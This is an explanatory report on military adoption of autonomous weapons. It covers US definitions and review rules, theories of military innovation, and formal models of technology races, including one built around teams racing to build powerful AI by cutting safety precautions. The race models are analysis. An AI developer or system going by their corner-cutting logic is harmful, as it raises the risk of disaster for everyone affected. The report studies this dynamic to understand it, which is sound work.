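# Will armed forces adopt autonomous weapons cautiously or race to field them? What past military innovation suggests

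## What "cautious" and "racing" mean for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A machine is autonomous in a particular task if it carries out that task with no person directing it, so a drone can be autonomous in navigation but still need a person to choose its target. Armed forces have had a few kinds of autonomous weapon for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles or to hunt radars. Software that recognises vehicles and people in camera images has since made many more kinds possible. The war in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links that drones depend on, has given armies a pressing reason to want autonomous weapons.

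Some people who study armed forces expect them to adopt autonomous weapons cautiously, because commanders dislike weapons they cannot predict. Others expect a race in which fear of a rival pushes each side to field weapons that nobody has properly tested. This disagreement is partly about what "cautious" and "racing" mean, so this report defines those terms first.

### Degrees of autonomy

Diplomats have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Many writers use the American definition, which is set out in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued this policy in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days. The 2023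 directive's categories depend on what the human does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or target groups, that a person has selected. A typical example is the fire-and-forget missile. A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft, launches, and turns for home while the missile's seeker follows the target. The weapon's software may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot, and provide terminal guidance, which means steering the last stretch to the chosen target. The Department of Defense requires a target group to be specific, such as a formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes, such as every tank of a certain model.

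A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. Many warships carry a radar-directed gun that works this way against incoming missiles. The crew switches it to automatic when an attack looks likely, the gun fires at whatever matches its settings, and an officer can shut it off. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody is in a position to intervene. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters without human approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) classes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the American definition, which covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition also covers the ship's gun, because supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous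 ones. People also commonly describe this scale by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

A weapon's category can depend as much on its settings and orders as on its engineering. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other Altius drones. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. That makes the Altius semi-autonomous in practice, but a change of policy could put it in a different category.

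Just Security describes another case that it finds the directive doesn't resolve. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a scout aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the swarm then hits an unlawful target, it is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

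American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although news reports often say that it does. A Department of Defense directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A US government paper of 2018 called the word flexible, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. According to a Congressional Research Service note (2026), the directive's requirement means that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own. Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule. In a June 2026 NOTUS article, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", a phrase the directive does not use.

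The Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons rather than banning them. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment, not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

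### Two questions that debate often merges

Here, adoption means taking a technology into regular use, with the training, doctrine and organisation it needs, so buying a hundred drones for trials does not count. Forces can differ in how fast and how widely they adopt autonomous functions, and in how tightly they bound them. A force bounds autonomy by confining it to a set area, time, task and class of target, so that people can predict and test what the weapon will do. Department of Defense rules set limits of this kind by requiring a weapon to complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or request further instructions.

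In ordinary debate, "cautious" means both slow and bounded, and "racing" means both fast and unbounded. Adoption can also be slow and unbounded, or fast and bounded, so there are four possible outcomes.

A navy that spends ten years testing a missile-defence gun, then installs it ship by ship, is slow and bounded. The gun is autonomous but still tightly bounded, because it fires only at fast objects approaching the ship. An army that buys a hundred thousand drones in two years, each able to steer only to a target its pilot has picked, is fast and bounded. A force that builds a handful of drones to roam a wide region for days and attack whatever their software takes for a military vehicle is slow and unbounded. If this combination exists, it is probably in secret programmes or special units. A force that fields tens of thousands of the same roaming drones is fast and unbounded.

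Each outcome should leave different traces. The table gives the pattern one would expect; it does not report data.

| Outcome | Numbers in regular use | Attacks in which a person chose the target | Testing before fielding | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and bounded | Few, rising over many years | Nearly all, apart from missile defence | Years, repeated after software changes | Some refusals, waivers rare |
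| Fast and bounded | Many within a few years | Nearly all | Short for each model, but repeated at every update | Few weapons need senior review, waivers rare |
| Slow and unbounded | Few | A small share for the weapons concerned | Possibly long, yet unable to cover the conditions of use | A few approvals, broad in scope |
| Fast and unbounded | Many within a few years | A falling share | Months or less, or in combat itself | Frequent waivers, hardly any refusals |

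Speed is separate from looseness but can cause it, because a force needs time to test whether a weapon stays within its bounds. The worry about a race is that pressure from a rival will lead forces to field systems with less testing or human control than they would otherwise accept. Time spent on testing is therefore a useful indicator, though a crude one, since ten months may be ample for a drone that homes in on one chosen truck and ten years may be too little for one that searches a city. Even a careful force accepts some errors. The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

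Of the four indicators, outsiders can usually observe only the numbers. They can seldom see whether a person or the software chose the target, because the same drone may run in either mode. The V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous in 2025, is an example. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later they write that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. These statements contradict each other, and counting V2Us would not show which is right.

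The share of attacks that a person chose can also overstate human control. Bondar and Mande point out that software now combines sensor reports and assigns targets before any drone takes off. An officer who approves the software's suggestions every few seconds formally chooses the targets but may exercise very little judgement.

Approvals are even harder to interpret. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom the Pentagon put in charge of revising the directive in 2022, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. That could mean that no one had wanted a weapon that needed it, that developers had kept their projects inside the exempt categories, or that the prospect of review had deterred them, a form of restraint that would leave no record of refusals. Little has come out since.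 DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the process to specific weapons. Congress has required by law a yearly report on approvals and deployments through 2029 and notice of any waiver, so its members should know more than the public does.

Written rules are weak evidence of what armed forces do. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon projects using AI, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

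### Why a force might want autonomy, and why it might not

Jamming is the most obvious reason to make weapons more autonomous. A remotely piloted drone needs a continuous link to its operator, and an enemy who breaks the link usually defeats the drone. How much autonomy the drone needs depends on when the link fails. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target, could keep pursuing a target the operator had already selected if the connection dropped. This kind of terminal guidance solves the problem for roughly the last kilometre, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. If jamming cuts the link before the drone has found a target, the force must either let the machine choose one or give up the mission.

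Speed matters most in defence, because missiles can arrive too quickly or in too great a number for a crew to assign targets one at a time. The American exemption for supervised defensive weapons refers to this situation.

Piloted drones also need many people to operate them. CSIS estimates that a single strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone to watch the sensors, a payload engineer and a commander. A hundred simultaneous strikes would therefore occupy 300 to 600 people, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Using machines also keeps crews out of danger. After an American F-15E went down over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026, the effort to rescue two airmen involved 155 aircraft. Bondar and Mande argue for faster American adoption and choose examples that support their case, but the calculation does not depend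 on whether they are right.

The first motive for caution is a force's own safety, because a weapon that selects targets can attack its own side. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and warned that the United States could lose bases or overflight rights in other countries after a bad incident. Gallego added that an enemy who understood this might trick a hastily fielded system into causing one. The Department of Defense lists decoys, false signals, coding errors and infiltration of the supply chain among the possible causes of failure.

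Commanders also risk losing control over where and when an attack happens, and a weapon that selects when to strike is hard to coordinate with nearby troops. Horowitz told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders' interest in control and reliability is the main reason to expect caution even without outside compulsion. But that interest protects the people commanders want to protect, and it protects bystanders only as far as commanders care about them or fear the consequences of harming them.

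The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on autonomous weapons, citing these rules and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a machine's choice. The American government replied in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. A given weapon could break the rules or help spare civilians, depending on how well it works in the places where people use it.

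Escalation is the least tangible of the worries, and both arguments for it rest on plausibility. Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war. In a crisis, a machine may also attack without orders, and the other side may think the attack was deliberate.

Most of the benefits on this list come from having many machines that need few people, and most of the drawbacks come from letting those machines choose freely. If nothing else mattered, a sensible force would adopt the weapons quickly and keep tight bounds on them. It could loosen them if an enemy's jamming made the bounds too great a handicap, or if a rival seemed to be gaining by having none. US officials have said that they may have to develop fully autonomous weapons if competitors do.

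### What past innovation can tell

Motives alone are not enough to predict whether armed forces will adopt autonomous weapons cautiously or race to field them, and the record of what they have done so far is short and largely secret. Researchers therefore study earlier technologies, such as the aircraft carrier and the guided missile, whose value was uncertain when armed forces had to decide how much to commit to them. Although those technologies differ greatly from today's, military organisations have changed less. Officers still compete for budgets and promotion, new equipment still threatens old specialities, and staffs still guess at what a rival is building.

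This evidence has two main weaknesses. The first is that there are few cases. Suppose four conditions might matter: a strong rival, a war in progress, support from senior officers, and a low price. Each can be present or absent, which makes sixteen possible combinations, but there are perhaps a dozen well-documented innovations. The second weakness is that the cases are not independent, because armed forces watch and copy one another.

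The other weakness is that historians mostly write about cases that became famous. They have written far more about aircraft carriers, because carriers won battles, than about the American project to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which Washington cancelled in 1961 after some fifteen years of work. A sample of technologies that succeeded makes hesitation look foolish and haste look wise. Notorious accidents bias the sample the other way, since a force that skipped precautions without suffering an accident seldom attracts an inquiry. Comparing several countries that faced the same technology in the same years partly corrects the problem, because it includes those that bought late or declined.

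## Theories of why armed forces change or resist change

Armed forces train thousands of people to do dangerous work the same way every time, which makes it hard to change how they work. The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation* quotes the political scientist Stephen Rosen as saying that military organisations struggle to change because "they are designed not to change". They do change, though, and scholars have argued since the 1980s about who makes them do it.

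In a 2006 review, Adam Grissom sorted explanations of military innovation by where they put the cause: in relations between politicians and officers, in rivalry between services, in bargaining within one service, or in military culture. *Organising Military Innovation* (Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey, 2025) still uses much the same division. Grissom added that researchers had by then rejected the idea that either a new technology or fear of a foreign rival is enough to make a force innovate. They came to treat both as conditions that permit change but don't explain any particular case of it. If these researchers are right, a race to field autonomous weapons would require not only a feared rival and working software but also supporters who win the argument for the weapons within their own government or armed forces.

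These theories concern whether and when armed forces change. They mostly don't cover how tightly a force will control a new weapon, so conclusions about limits on autonomy have to be inferred from them and are less reliable than conclusions about how fast forces will adopt autonomous weapons.

### Politicians who intervene and officers who promote

Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), drew on organisation theory and on the idea that states respond to threats. Officers want secure budgets, freedom from outside interference and as little uncertainty as possible. According to a Niskanen Center summary of Posen's later work, uncertainty troubles them more than it troubles other officials because politicians may step in and soldiers get few chances to practise their trade realistically. A settled doctrine reduces that uncertainty, so officers defend it. The doctrine changes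 when politicians become alarmed enough about war to overrule them. Since politicians lack military expertise, they need an ally among the officers, whom Posen calls a maverick.

Posen's cases were Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. The leaders of the Royal Air Force wanted bombers, but in late 1937 ministers who expected a German air attack made them give priority to fighters, which won the Battle of Britain in 1940. French politicians interfered less, and the French army kept to its "methodical battle", a slow form of fighting under close central control. The British change was only partly the ministers' doing, however, because air force officers had been building an air-defence organisation since the First World War.

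On this theory, armed forces will adopt autonomous weapons slowly while politicians feel safe and quickly after a scare or a defeat. Officers who dislike uncertainty should want tight limits on the weapons, so they would slow down an impatient government. *Operationalizing Sea Power*, a study of US Navy doctrine from 1946 to 2016, concludes that civilian intervention plays a part in change but cannot make it last, because the organisation returns to its preferred path once the pressure lifts.

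Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, gives politicians a much smaller role. Rosen studied what he called major innovation, which forces one of a service's main combat arms to change how it fights and to drop or downgrade some of its traditional missions. By that standard, replacing fighter squadrons with aircraft that choose their own targets would be a major innovation, but adding target-recognition software to an existing missile would not.

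In Rosen's account, change begins when respected senior officers develop a new theory of how the next war will be fought and turn it into tasks that units can practise. They then create a route to high rank for young officers who master those tasks, as American admirals did for naval aviators, and these specialists eventually run the service. Without that route, ambitious officers avoid the new speciality and its advocates retire without reaching high rank. The evidence in Rosen's book comes mainly from American policy between 1905 and 1960, along with the British army's first tanks. It suggests that this process works better in peacetime, though slowly, than in war, when commanders have urgent needs and poor information about what is happening.

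Rosen also found that intelligence about likely enemies had little to do with most of these innovations, which is evidence against the view that fear of China or Russia will set the pace. A force that follows Rosen's pattern would take perhaps twenty years to adopt autonomous weapons fully, because a lieutenant takes that long to become a general. It would probably set good limits on the weapons, because it would have had time for trials. Where nobody can yet judge a technology's value, *Winning the Next War* favours building prototypes and hedging.

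Researchers at RAND, an American research institute that works for the Pentagon, compared the two accounts in *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999). They studied the Israeli forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese Army from 1965 to 1970, and the Chaco War of 1932 to 1935 between Bolivia and Paraguay. Their final list of indicators included senior advocates and open career paths, the conditions Rosen stresses. It included recent failure only as a possible indicator and left out civilian intervention. The result favours Rosen only weakly, because the report itself describes all three cases as successful innovation.

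### Rivalry between services

Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at MIT, thinks the Pentagon has too little infighting. In a 1996 article summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight*, he argued that competing services reveal each other's weaknesses to the politicians in charge and give them uniformed allies in a dispute. Competing services also innovate, because each fears losing a mission. When the Air Force came close to monopolising nuclear deterrence in the 1950s, the Navy responded with Polaris, a ballistic missile launched from submerged submarines.

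In *The politics of innovative military doctrine* (1996), Sapolsky's student Owen Cote tested the idea by comparing Polaris with a later submarine missile, Trident II. In both periods, national leaders worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's missiles and bombers on the ground, and the Navy had a better alternative. Cote found that the Navy offered Polaris as a replacement for the Air Force's weapons, and that the Air Force then made its own forces harder to destroy. By the time of Trident II, the services were cooperating. The Navy presented the missile as an addition to the land-based force, and the Air Force made no similar improvement. Cote concluded that relations between the services explained the difference better than civilian pressure or bargaining inside the Navy did, and that politicians can deliberately encourage competition. The evidence is one pair of cases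 from different decades, and Cote describes the link in the Trident case as somewhat weaker.

Rivalry between the services encourages change only if they have something to win. CSIS's *Bad Idea*, an argument for more competition, points out that the Air Force once took almost half of the American defence budget, which gave the other services a strong reason to attack its plans. Since the Kennedy administration each service has received a fairly steady share, and they have learned to keep their quarrels quiet and lobby together for a larger total. In 2020 *Interservice rivalries*, from the Center for a New American Security, proposed making the services compete again, with extra money for whichever best solved a given operational problem. If a defence secretary offered such money for a way to sink an invasion fleet, for example, several services might propose autonomous weapons at once.

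But a service that fights for its budget also fights for the equipment it already has. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, expects an army to argue for destroying a target with artillery and infantry even where a cruise missile would cost less. Michael Horowitz, who later led the revision of the Pentagon's directive, saw this happening with drones. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) describes an Air Force led by fighter pilots that hesitated to invest in uncrewed aircraft. The Navy's experimental X-47B drone could land itself on a carrier and might have led to a stealthy attack aircraft, but the Navy chose to pay for a drone tanker to refuel crewed jets instead.

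### Key West, 1948

Both effects appear in the best-known attempt to settle such a quarrel. The US Air Force became independent in 1947, when budgets were falling and both it and the Navy wanted to deliver nuclear weapons. In March 1948 Defense Secretary James Forrestal met the service chiefs at Key West, Florida, to address the question "Who will do what with what?", as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

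The chiefs agreed that strategic bombing belonged to the Air Force. The Navy kept its aircraft and could attack inland targets relevant to its own missions, but promised not to build a strategic air force. That August, a second meeting at Newport, Rhode Island, gave the Navy access to nuclear weapons and a part in planning their use, according to Wolf (1987), in *The United States Air Force*, an official collection of the documents. *A New Look at Roles and Missions* (2008), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how the Navy then pressed on with a "supercarrier" big enough for nuclear bombers and planned to field two nuclear-capable aircraft by 1950. Forrestal's successor cancelled the ship in April 1949, and naval officers responded by campaigning unsuccessfully against the Air Force's new bomber, the B-36.

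Rivalry sped up naval nuclear weapons and, after the supercarrier, helped to produce Polaris. It had a different effect on air support for ground troops. Key West and later agreements gave that job to the Air Force and repeatedly barred the Army from doing it with its own aircraft. Wolf records that the Air Force then let its capacity for the work decline because it preferred multi-role fighters and nuclear operations. The troops had to wait until the Army, which kept acquiring aircraft, found a way around the rules. By the mid-1970s Army helicopters were doing a large part of the job, and the Air Force was buying attack aircraft again.

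The same thing could happen with autonomous weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force repeatedly asked for primary responsibility for drones and that the Pentagon repeatedly refused. This is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's account of an Air Force reluctant to buy drones, unless the Air Force wanted the role partly to control how many anyone bought. A service that wins responsibility for a mission may still carry it out without enthusiasm.

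Whether armed forces adopt a weapon also depends a good deal on how they classify it. In the 1950s the services argued over whether a guided missile was artillery, which would make it the Army's, or a pilotless aircraft, which would make it the Air Force's. In 1950 the Pentagon gave the Army the missiles that extended or replaced its guns, and gave the Air Force those that did the work of its support aircraft. A drone that searches for a target and dives into it could be classified as either ammunition or an aircraft. An army that classifies such drones as ammunition can buy them in bulk without consulting pilots.

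This history does not show that rivalry makes weapons either safer or more dangerous. A service bidding for a mission has a reason to oversell its weapon, and Sapolsky would answer that its rivals have an equal reason to expose the faults. But such exposure can be unreliable. During the B-36 affair, an anonymous document accused the bomber's backers of fraud. An assistant to the Navy's under secretary had written it, with help from an officer in a unit the Navy had set up for the campaign.

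### Beliefs about war, and change from below

Scholars who study culture think these theories assume too much about what officers want. Elizabeth Kier studied the same French army as Posen but explained its doctrine differently. In 1928 French politicians cut conscript service to one year, largely because the left distrusted a professional army at home. French officers were convinced that one-year conscripts could not carry out fast attacks, so they settled on a defensive doctrine. Officers in another country might have thought such conscripts capable of attacking. Dima Adamsky compared how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel adopted precision weapons and the electronics that guided them. Soviet theorists described the coming revolution in warfare before Soviet industry could build much of the technology. The Americans built the weapons first and worked out their implications for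 warfare later, and the Israelis used them in combat well before they had a theory.

If this is right, forces with the same software and the same enemy will set different limits on autonomy. An army that prizes the initiative of junior leaders might let a lieutenant release a weapon that searches for its own targets, while one that reserves decisions for headquarters might forbid this, or might prefer to rely on the weapon rather than the lieutenant. Horowitz suggests that autocracies, which do not trust their own people, may like weapons that depend on fewer of them.

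Culture can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Isaacson and colleagues left it out of their framework because they judged its record weak. Horowitz is more sympathetic but warns of circular reasoning, because it is hard to tell whether a force is open to a technology until it has tried to adopt it. To avoid this, researchers need to record a description of the force's culture before the weapon arrives.

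Grissom's main complaint was that the field had studied generals and ministers but neglected innovation by soldiers in combat units. The German 88-millimetre gun is an example. Its designers meant it for use against aircraft, but German crews in the Spanish Civil War fired it at tanks. An army review in 1937 still dismissed it as an anti-tank weapon, yet it became one of the most feared anti-tank guns of the Second World War.

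Many writers would call this adaptation and reserve "innovation" for larger changes made in peacetime. Rosen's theory depends on a distinction of this kind, which the war in Ukraine has made hard to draw. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), by the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko, argues that small units and volunteers began with commercial drones, that success in combat brought them money, and that in February 2024, after about two years of full-scale war, the state made unmanned systems a separate branch of the armed forces. Zhuiko has worked in military communications and his account is flattering, but the new branch exists and meets much of Rosen's definition of a major innovation. It also partly supports Rosen's theory, since a separate branch can promote its own specialists. Ukraine's senior leaders became involved late, when they made permanent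 what frontline units had already developed.

Stott and colleagues say it is contested whether bottom-up change can spread beyond the units that start it. Soldiers under fire have strong reasons to drop any restriction that stops a weapon from working, and equally strong reasons to reject a weapon that might attack them. Bottom-up change should therefore be fast, and its restrictions should vary from one part of the front to another.

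### Who can afford to change

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory concerns who is able to copy an innovation once it has appeared somewhere and others can see that it works.

Whether armed forces adopt autonomous weapons cautiously or race to field them depends on what Horowitz calls financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity is the cost of adopting an innovation, especially the price of each piece of hardware. It falls when the underlying technology has civilian uses, because companies then spread it for profit. Organisational capital is a force's ability to absorb disruption, which is greatest when an innovation changes what the force regards as its central task or lowers the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots. Forces cope better with disruption if they spend heavily on research, are fairly young organisations and define their task broadly.

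If an innovation is cheap and fits existing units, nearly everyone adopts it and nobody keeps a lead for long. If it is expensive but fits, rich forces adopt it and pull further ahead. Established powers should worry about innovations that are cheap but disruptive, because these suit young forces and insurgents, who have less to dismantle. When an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, as carrier warfare was, very few forces manage to adopt it. Horowitz's *The diffusion of military power* lists options for those that cannot adopt an innovation, including countering it, finding an ally and moving towards neutrality.

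Money matters less in this theory than one might expect. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. The Prussians were the first to combine them to move and mass an army quickly, and other countries had to reorganise to catch up.

Some uses of autonomy are easier to adopt than others. According to Horowitz, Project Maven, an American programme that used image recognition to sort through drone video, was easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's job or status. Adding terminal guidance to a piloted drone should be similarly easy, because the software costs little to copy and the pilot stays. Large swarms that replace crewed aircraft would require new specialists and new promotion rules, and would leave fewer of the squadrons that now produce air force chiefs. Training the most advanced algorithms may also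 need more computing power than most countries can buy, although running them takes far less.

Horowitz argues that senior officers trust a technology more if its behavior is predictable and explainable, and that operators will use AI only if it is at least as effective or reliable as what they have. This argument gives a clearer prediction than most of the theories about how limits on autonomy will affect adoption. Weapons with tightly limited autonomy should spread first and fastest. Weapons with looser limits should appear first in forces with little to lose, which may not be the most careful ones.

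A force can also buy a technology without absorbing it. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, an extract from their book *Information in War*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) argue from a century of cases that American forces have struggled to turn new information technology into better ways of fighting. Their main precedent is General Gordon Sullivan's attempt to digitise the US Army in the 1990s. Sullivan wanted new kinds of unit, but entrenched interests resisted, and the Army had to keep supplying troops for operations in Africa, the Middle East and the Balkans. Change on the scale he wanted took another generation.

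The book sketches four futures for AI in the American armed forces, each centred on a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. In "Fragmented Development", set in 2040, the armed forces have plenty of money for AI but hardly change their organisation. The Air Force questions a colonel whose swarm experiment challenged the design of fighter squadrons. The head of the Marine Corps hints that retired marines will flood Congress with calls for the chairman's resignation if she shrinks the infantry any further. Younger officers, who grew up with computers, simply add algorithms to the staffs and divisions that promoted them. Older commanders let machines sort information and suggest plans but keep judgement for themselves. Humans keep control in this future largely because it protects their rank, and the officers who succeed them might give it up.

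This is fiction, and shows only that its writers find such an outcome plausible. They suggest checking whether armed forces create new formations and command arrangements, since putting new software into existing units is a sign of slow and uneven change.

### Where the theories disagree

The table sets out what each theory implies for autonomous weapons.

| Theory | Condition for change | Speed of adoption | Bounds on autonomy |
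|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian intervention | Politicians fear a war or have just lost one | Slow, then sudden | Officers want them tight; frightened politicians may loosen them |
| New career paths | Respected senior officers protect and promote specialists | About a generation | Tight in peacetime, when there is time for trials |
| Interservice rivalry | Services can win or lose missions and money | Fast for a contested mission, slow where a service's main platform is at risk | Unclear |
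| Culture | The weapon suits officers' beliefs about command | Differs between forces facing the same threat | Differ between forces, but stable within each |
| Change from below | Combat units can buy and alter their own weapons | Fast locally; wider spread uncertain | Depend on local conditions, such as jamming |
| Adoption capacity | The force has the money and can absorb the disruption | Fast for additions to existing weapons, slow for replacements | Tightly bounded systems spread first |

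Posen and Rosen contradict each other most directly, and the order of events would help decide between them. Rosen's account fits better if a service creates a career path for drone and autonomy specialists before any minister demands one, while Posen's fits better if the path appears only after a political order. It would also help to see what remains of the change two or three years after the minister has left.

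Rosen and scholars who study change from below disagree about whether armed forces can make major innovations in wartime. Ukraine's drone branch will be a good test once the fighting stops, because a branch improvised in wartime might then lose its budget and best officers to older branches. If it still promotes its own people ten years later, major innovation in wartime is possible.

Budgets should be better evidence of rivalry between services than speeches are. A service that buys autonomous weapons to launch from its existing ships and aircraft is protecting those ships and aircraft. If it gives up ships or squadrons to pay for the weapons, or loses money to another service that offers a better weapon, then the rivalry Sapolsky describes is driving change.

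Comparing two forces with similar money, equipment and need to reorganise can help separate the effects of culture from those of adoption capacity. Horowitz's theory predicts that such forces will adopt much the same things at much the same pace. If one still insists that a person choose every target and the other does not, beliefs about command are the more likely reason. Such pairs are rare, and even with them the theories may not explain every case. The outline of a course that Posen and Sapolsky taught, available on MIT OpenCourseWare, describes some innovations as matching the theories and others as "more mysterious".

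## Does competition make armed forces cut corners?

Most theories of military change explain it by domestic causes. But a foreign rival may still affect how carefully a force tests and limits a weapon it has decided to adopt.

Suppose one country automates its air defences so that they react faster than any crew could. It may only want to protect its cities, but its neighbour now doubts that its own missiles would get through, so it builds faster missiles or more of them. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond. Making a rival less secure can be useful because it may deter an attack, but it does harm when the rival's response leaves both countries worse off than if neither had begun.

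Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the original American policy on autonomous weapons, describes two ways competition over military AI could make armed forces cut corners in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). They might hand more decisions to machines to keep up with an enemy whose machines decide faster, until people could no longer control the fighting or stop it. Scharre compares this danger to automated share trading, which has produced sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading for a few minutes, but nobody can impose a pause on two states at war. Armed forces might also hurry weapons into service before testing them properly.

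### How a race erodes safety in theory

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known formal version of the worry about testing. Its model describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but is also meant to apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, c, set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

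In an example where two countries know each other's capabilities, Country A has a capability of 1.5, Country B has 1.2, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. B can beat that with a safety level just below 0.5, which gives it nearly a 50% chance of success, worth almost 0.5. If B stays behind, A succeeds with probability 0.8, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to B. So B cuts corners, and A has to do the same to stay ahead. This stops when A's safety level reaches 0.6, because B would then have to go below 0.3 to win. Winning would be worth less than 0.3 to B, while staying behind is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A wins with a 40% chance of disaster, although it was ahead from the start and both countries want to avoid a disaster.

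In general, if A has a lead of Δ and a safety level of s, and enmity is e, B gets just under s − Δ by overtaking and (1 − e)s by staying behind. The two are equal when s = Δ ÷ e, so A's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example were 1, the risk of disaster would be 70%. If enmity stayed at 0.5 but A's lead were 0.5, A would not need to cut safety at all.

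The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to races in which µ is 2 and n is the number of countries. Each percentage is an average over all the capabilities that the countries could be randomly assigned.

| What each country knows | Safety level (at most 1) | Risk with two countries, enmity 0.5 | Risk with two countries, enmity 1 | Risk with five countries, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
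| Nobody's capability | µ ÷ (e × n) | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | c ÷ (e × n − e + 1) | 19% | 33% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | Leader's lead ÷ e | 23% | 42% | 45% |

Enmity makes these races more dangerous. Extra competitors and, less obviously, information about capability usually do too. A leader that can see a rival close behind drops its precautions, and a country that knows only its own capability gambles if that capability is low. But when µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for countries to know everyone's capability than only their own. When µ is high and countries know only their own capability, extra competitors can reduce the risk, because only weak countries gamble and a weak country seldom beats many others. A high µ lowers the risk in every case, since dropping all precautions adds only one point to a country's score.

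The model fits autonomous weapons loosely. The competition to build them has no set end, the side that comes second still fields its weapons, and a batch of faulty drones is not a disaster for everyone. Its percentages therefore can't be used to predict what real armies will do. The model is more useful for showing how competition can lead a country to cut corners even though it would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone.

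### Luck, and countries that have fallen behind

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If k is a country's capability minus its safety level, country 1's chance of winning is exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)], where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A country whose k is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 10.

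More decisive races are usually more dangerous. The effect of learning a rival's capability also depends on how decisive the race is. It can reveal a wide gap, which calms both sides, or a narrow one, which makes both reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only when small leads decide the race. They expect this to be common when a new technology improves on an existing one, because effort then produces results fairly predictably. Terminal guidance for drones fits that description better than large cooperating swarms do. The researchers also find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's precautions matter, which is worrying for weapons that both sides will field.

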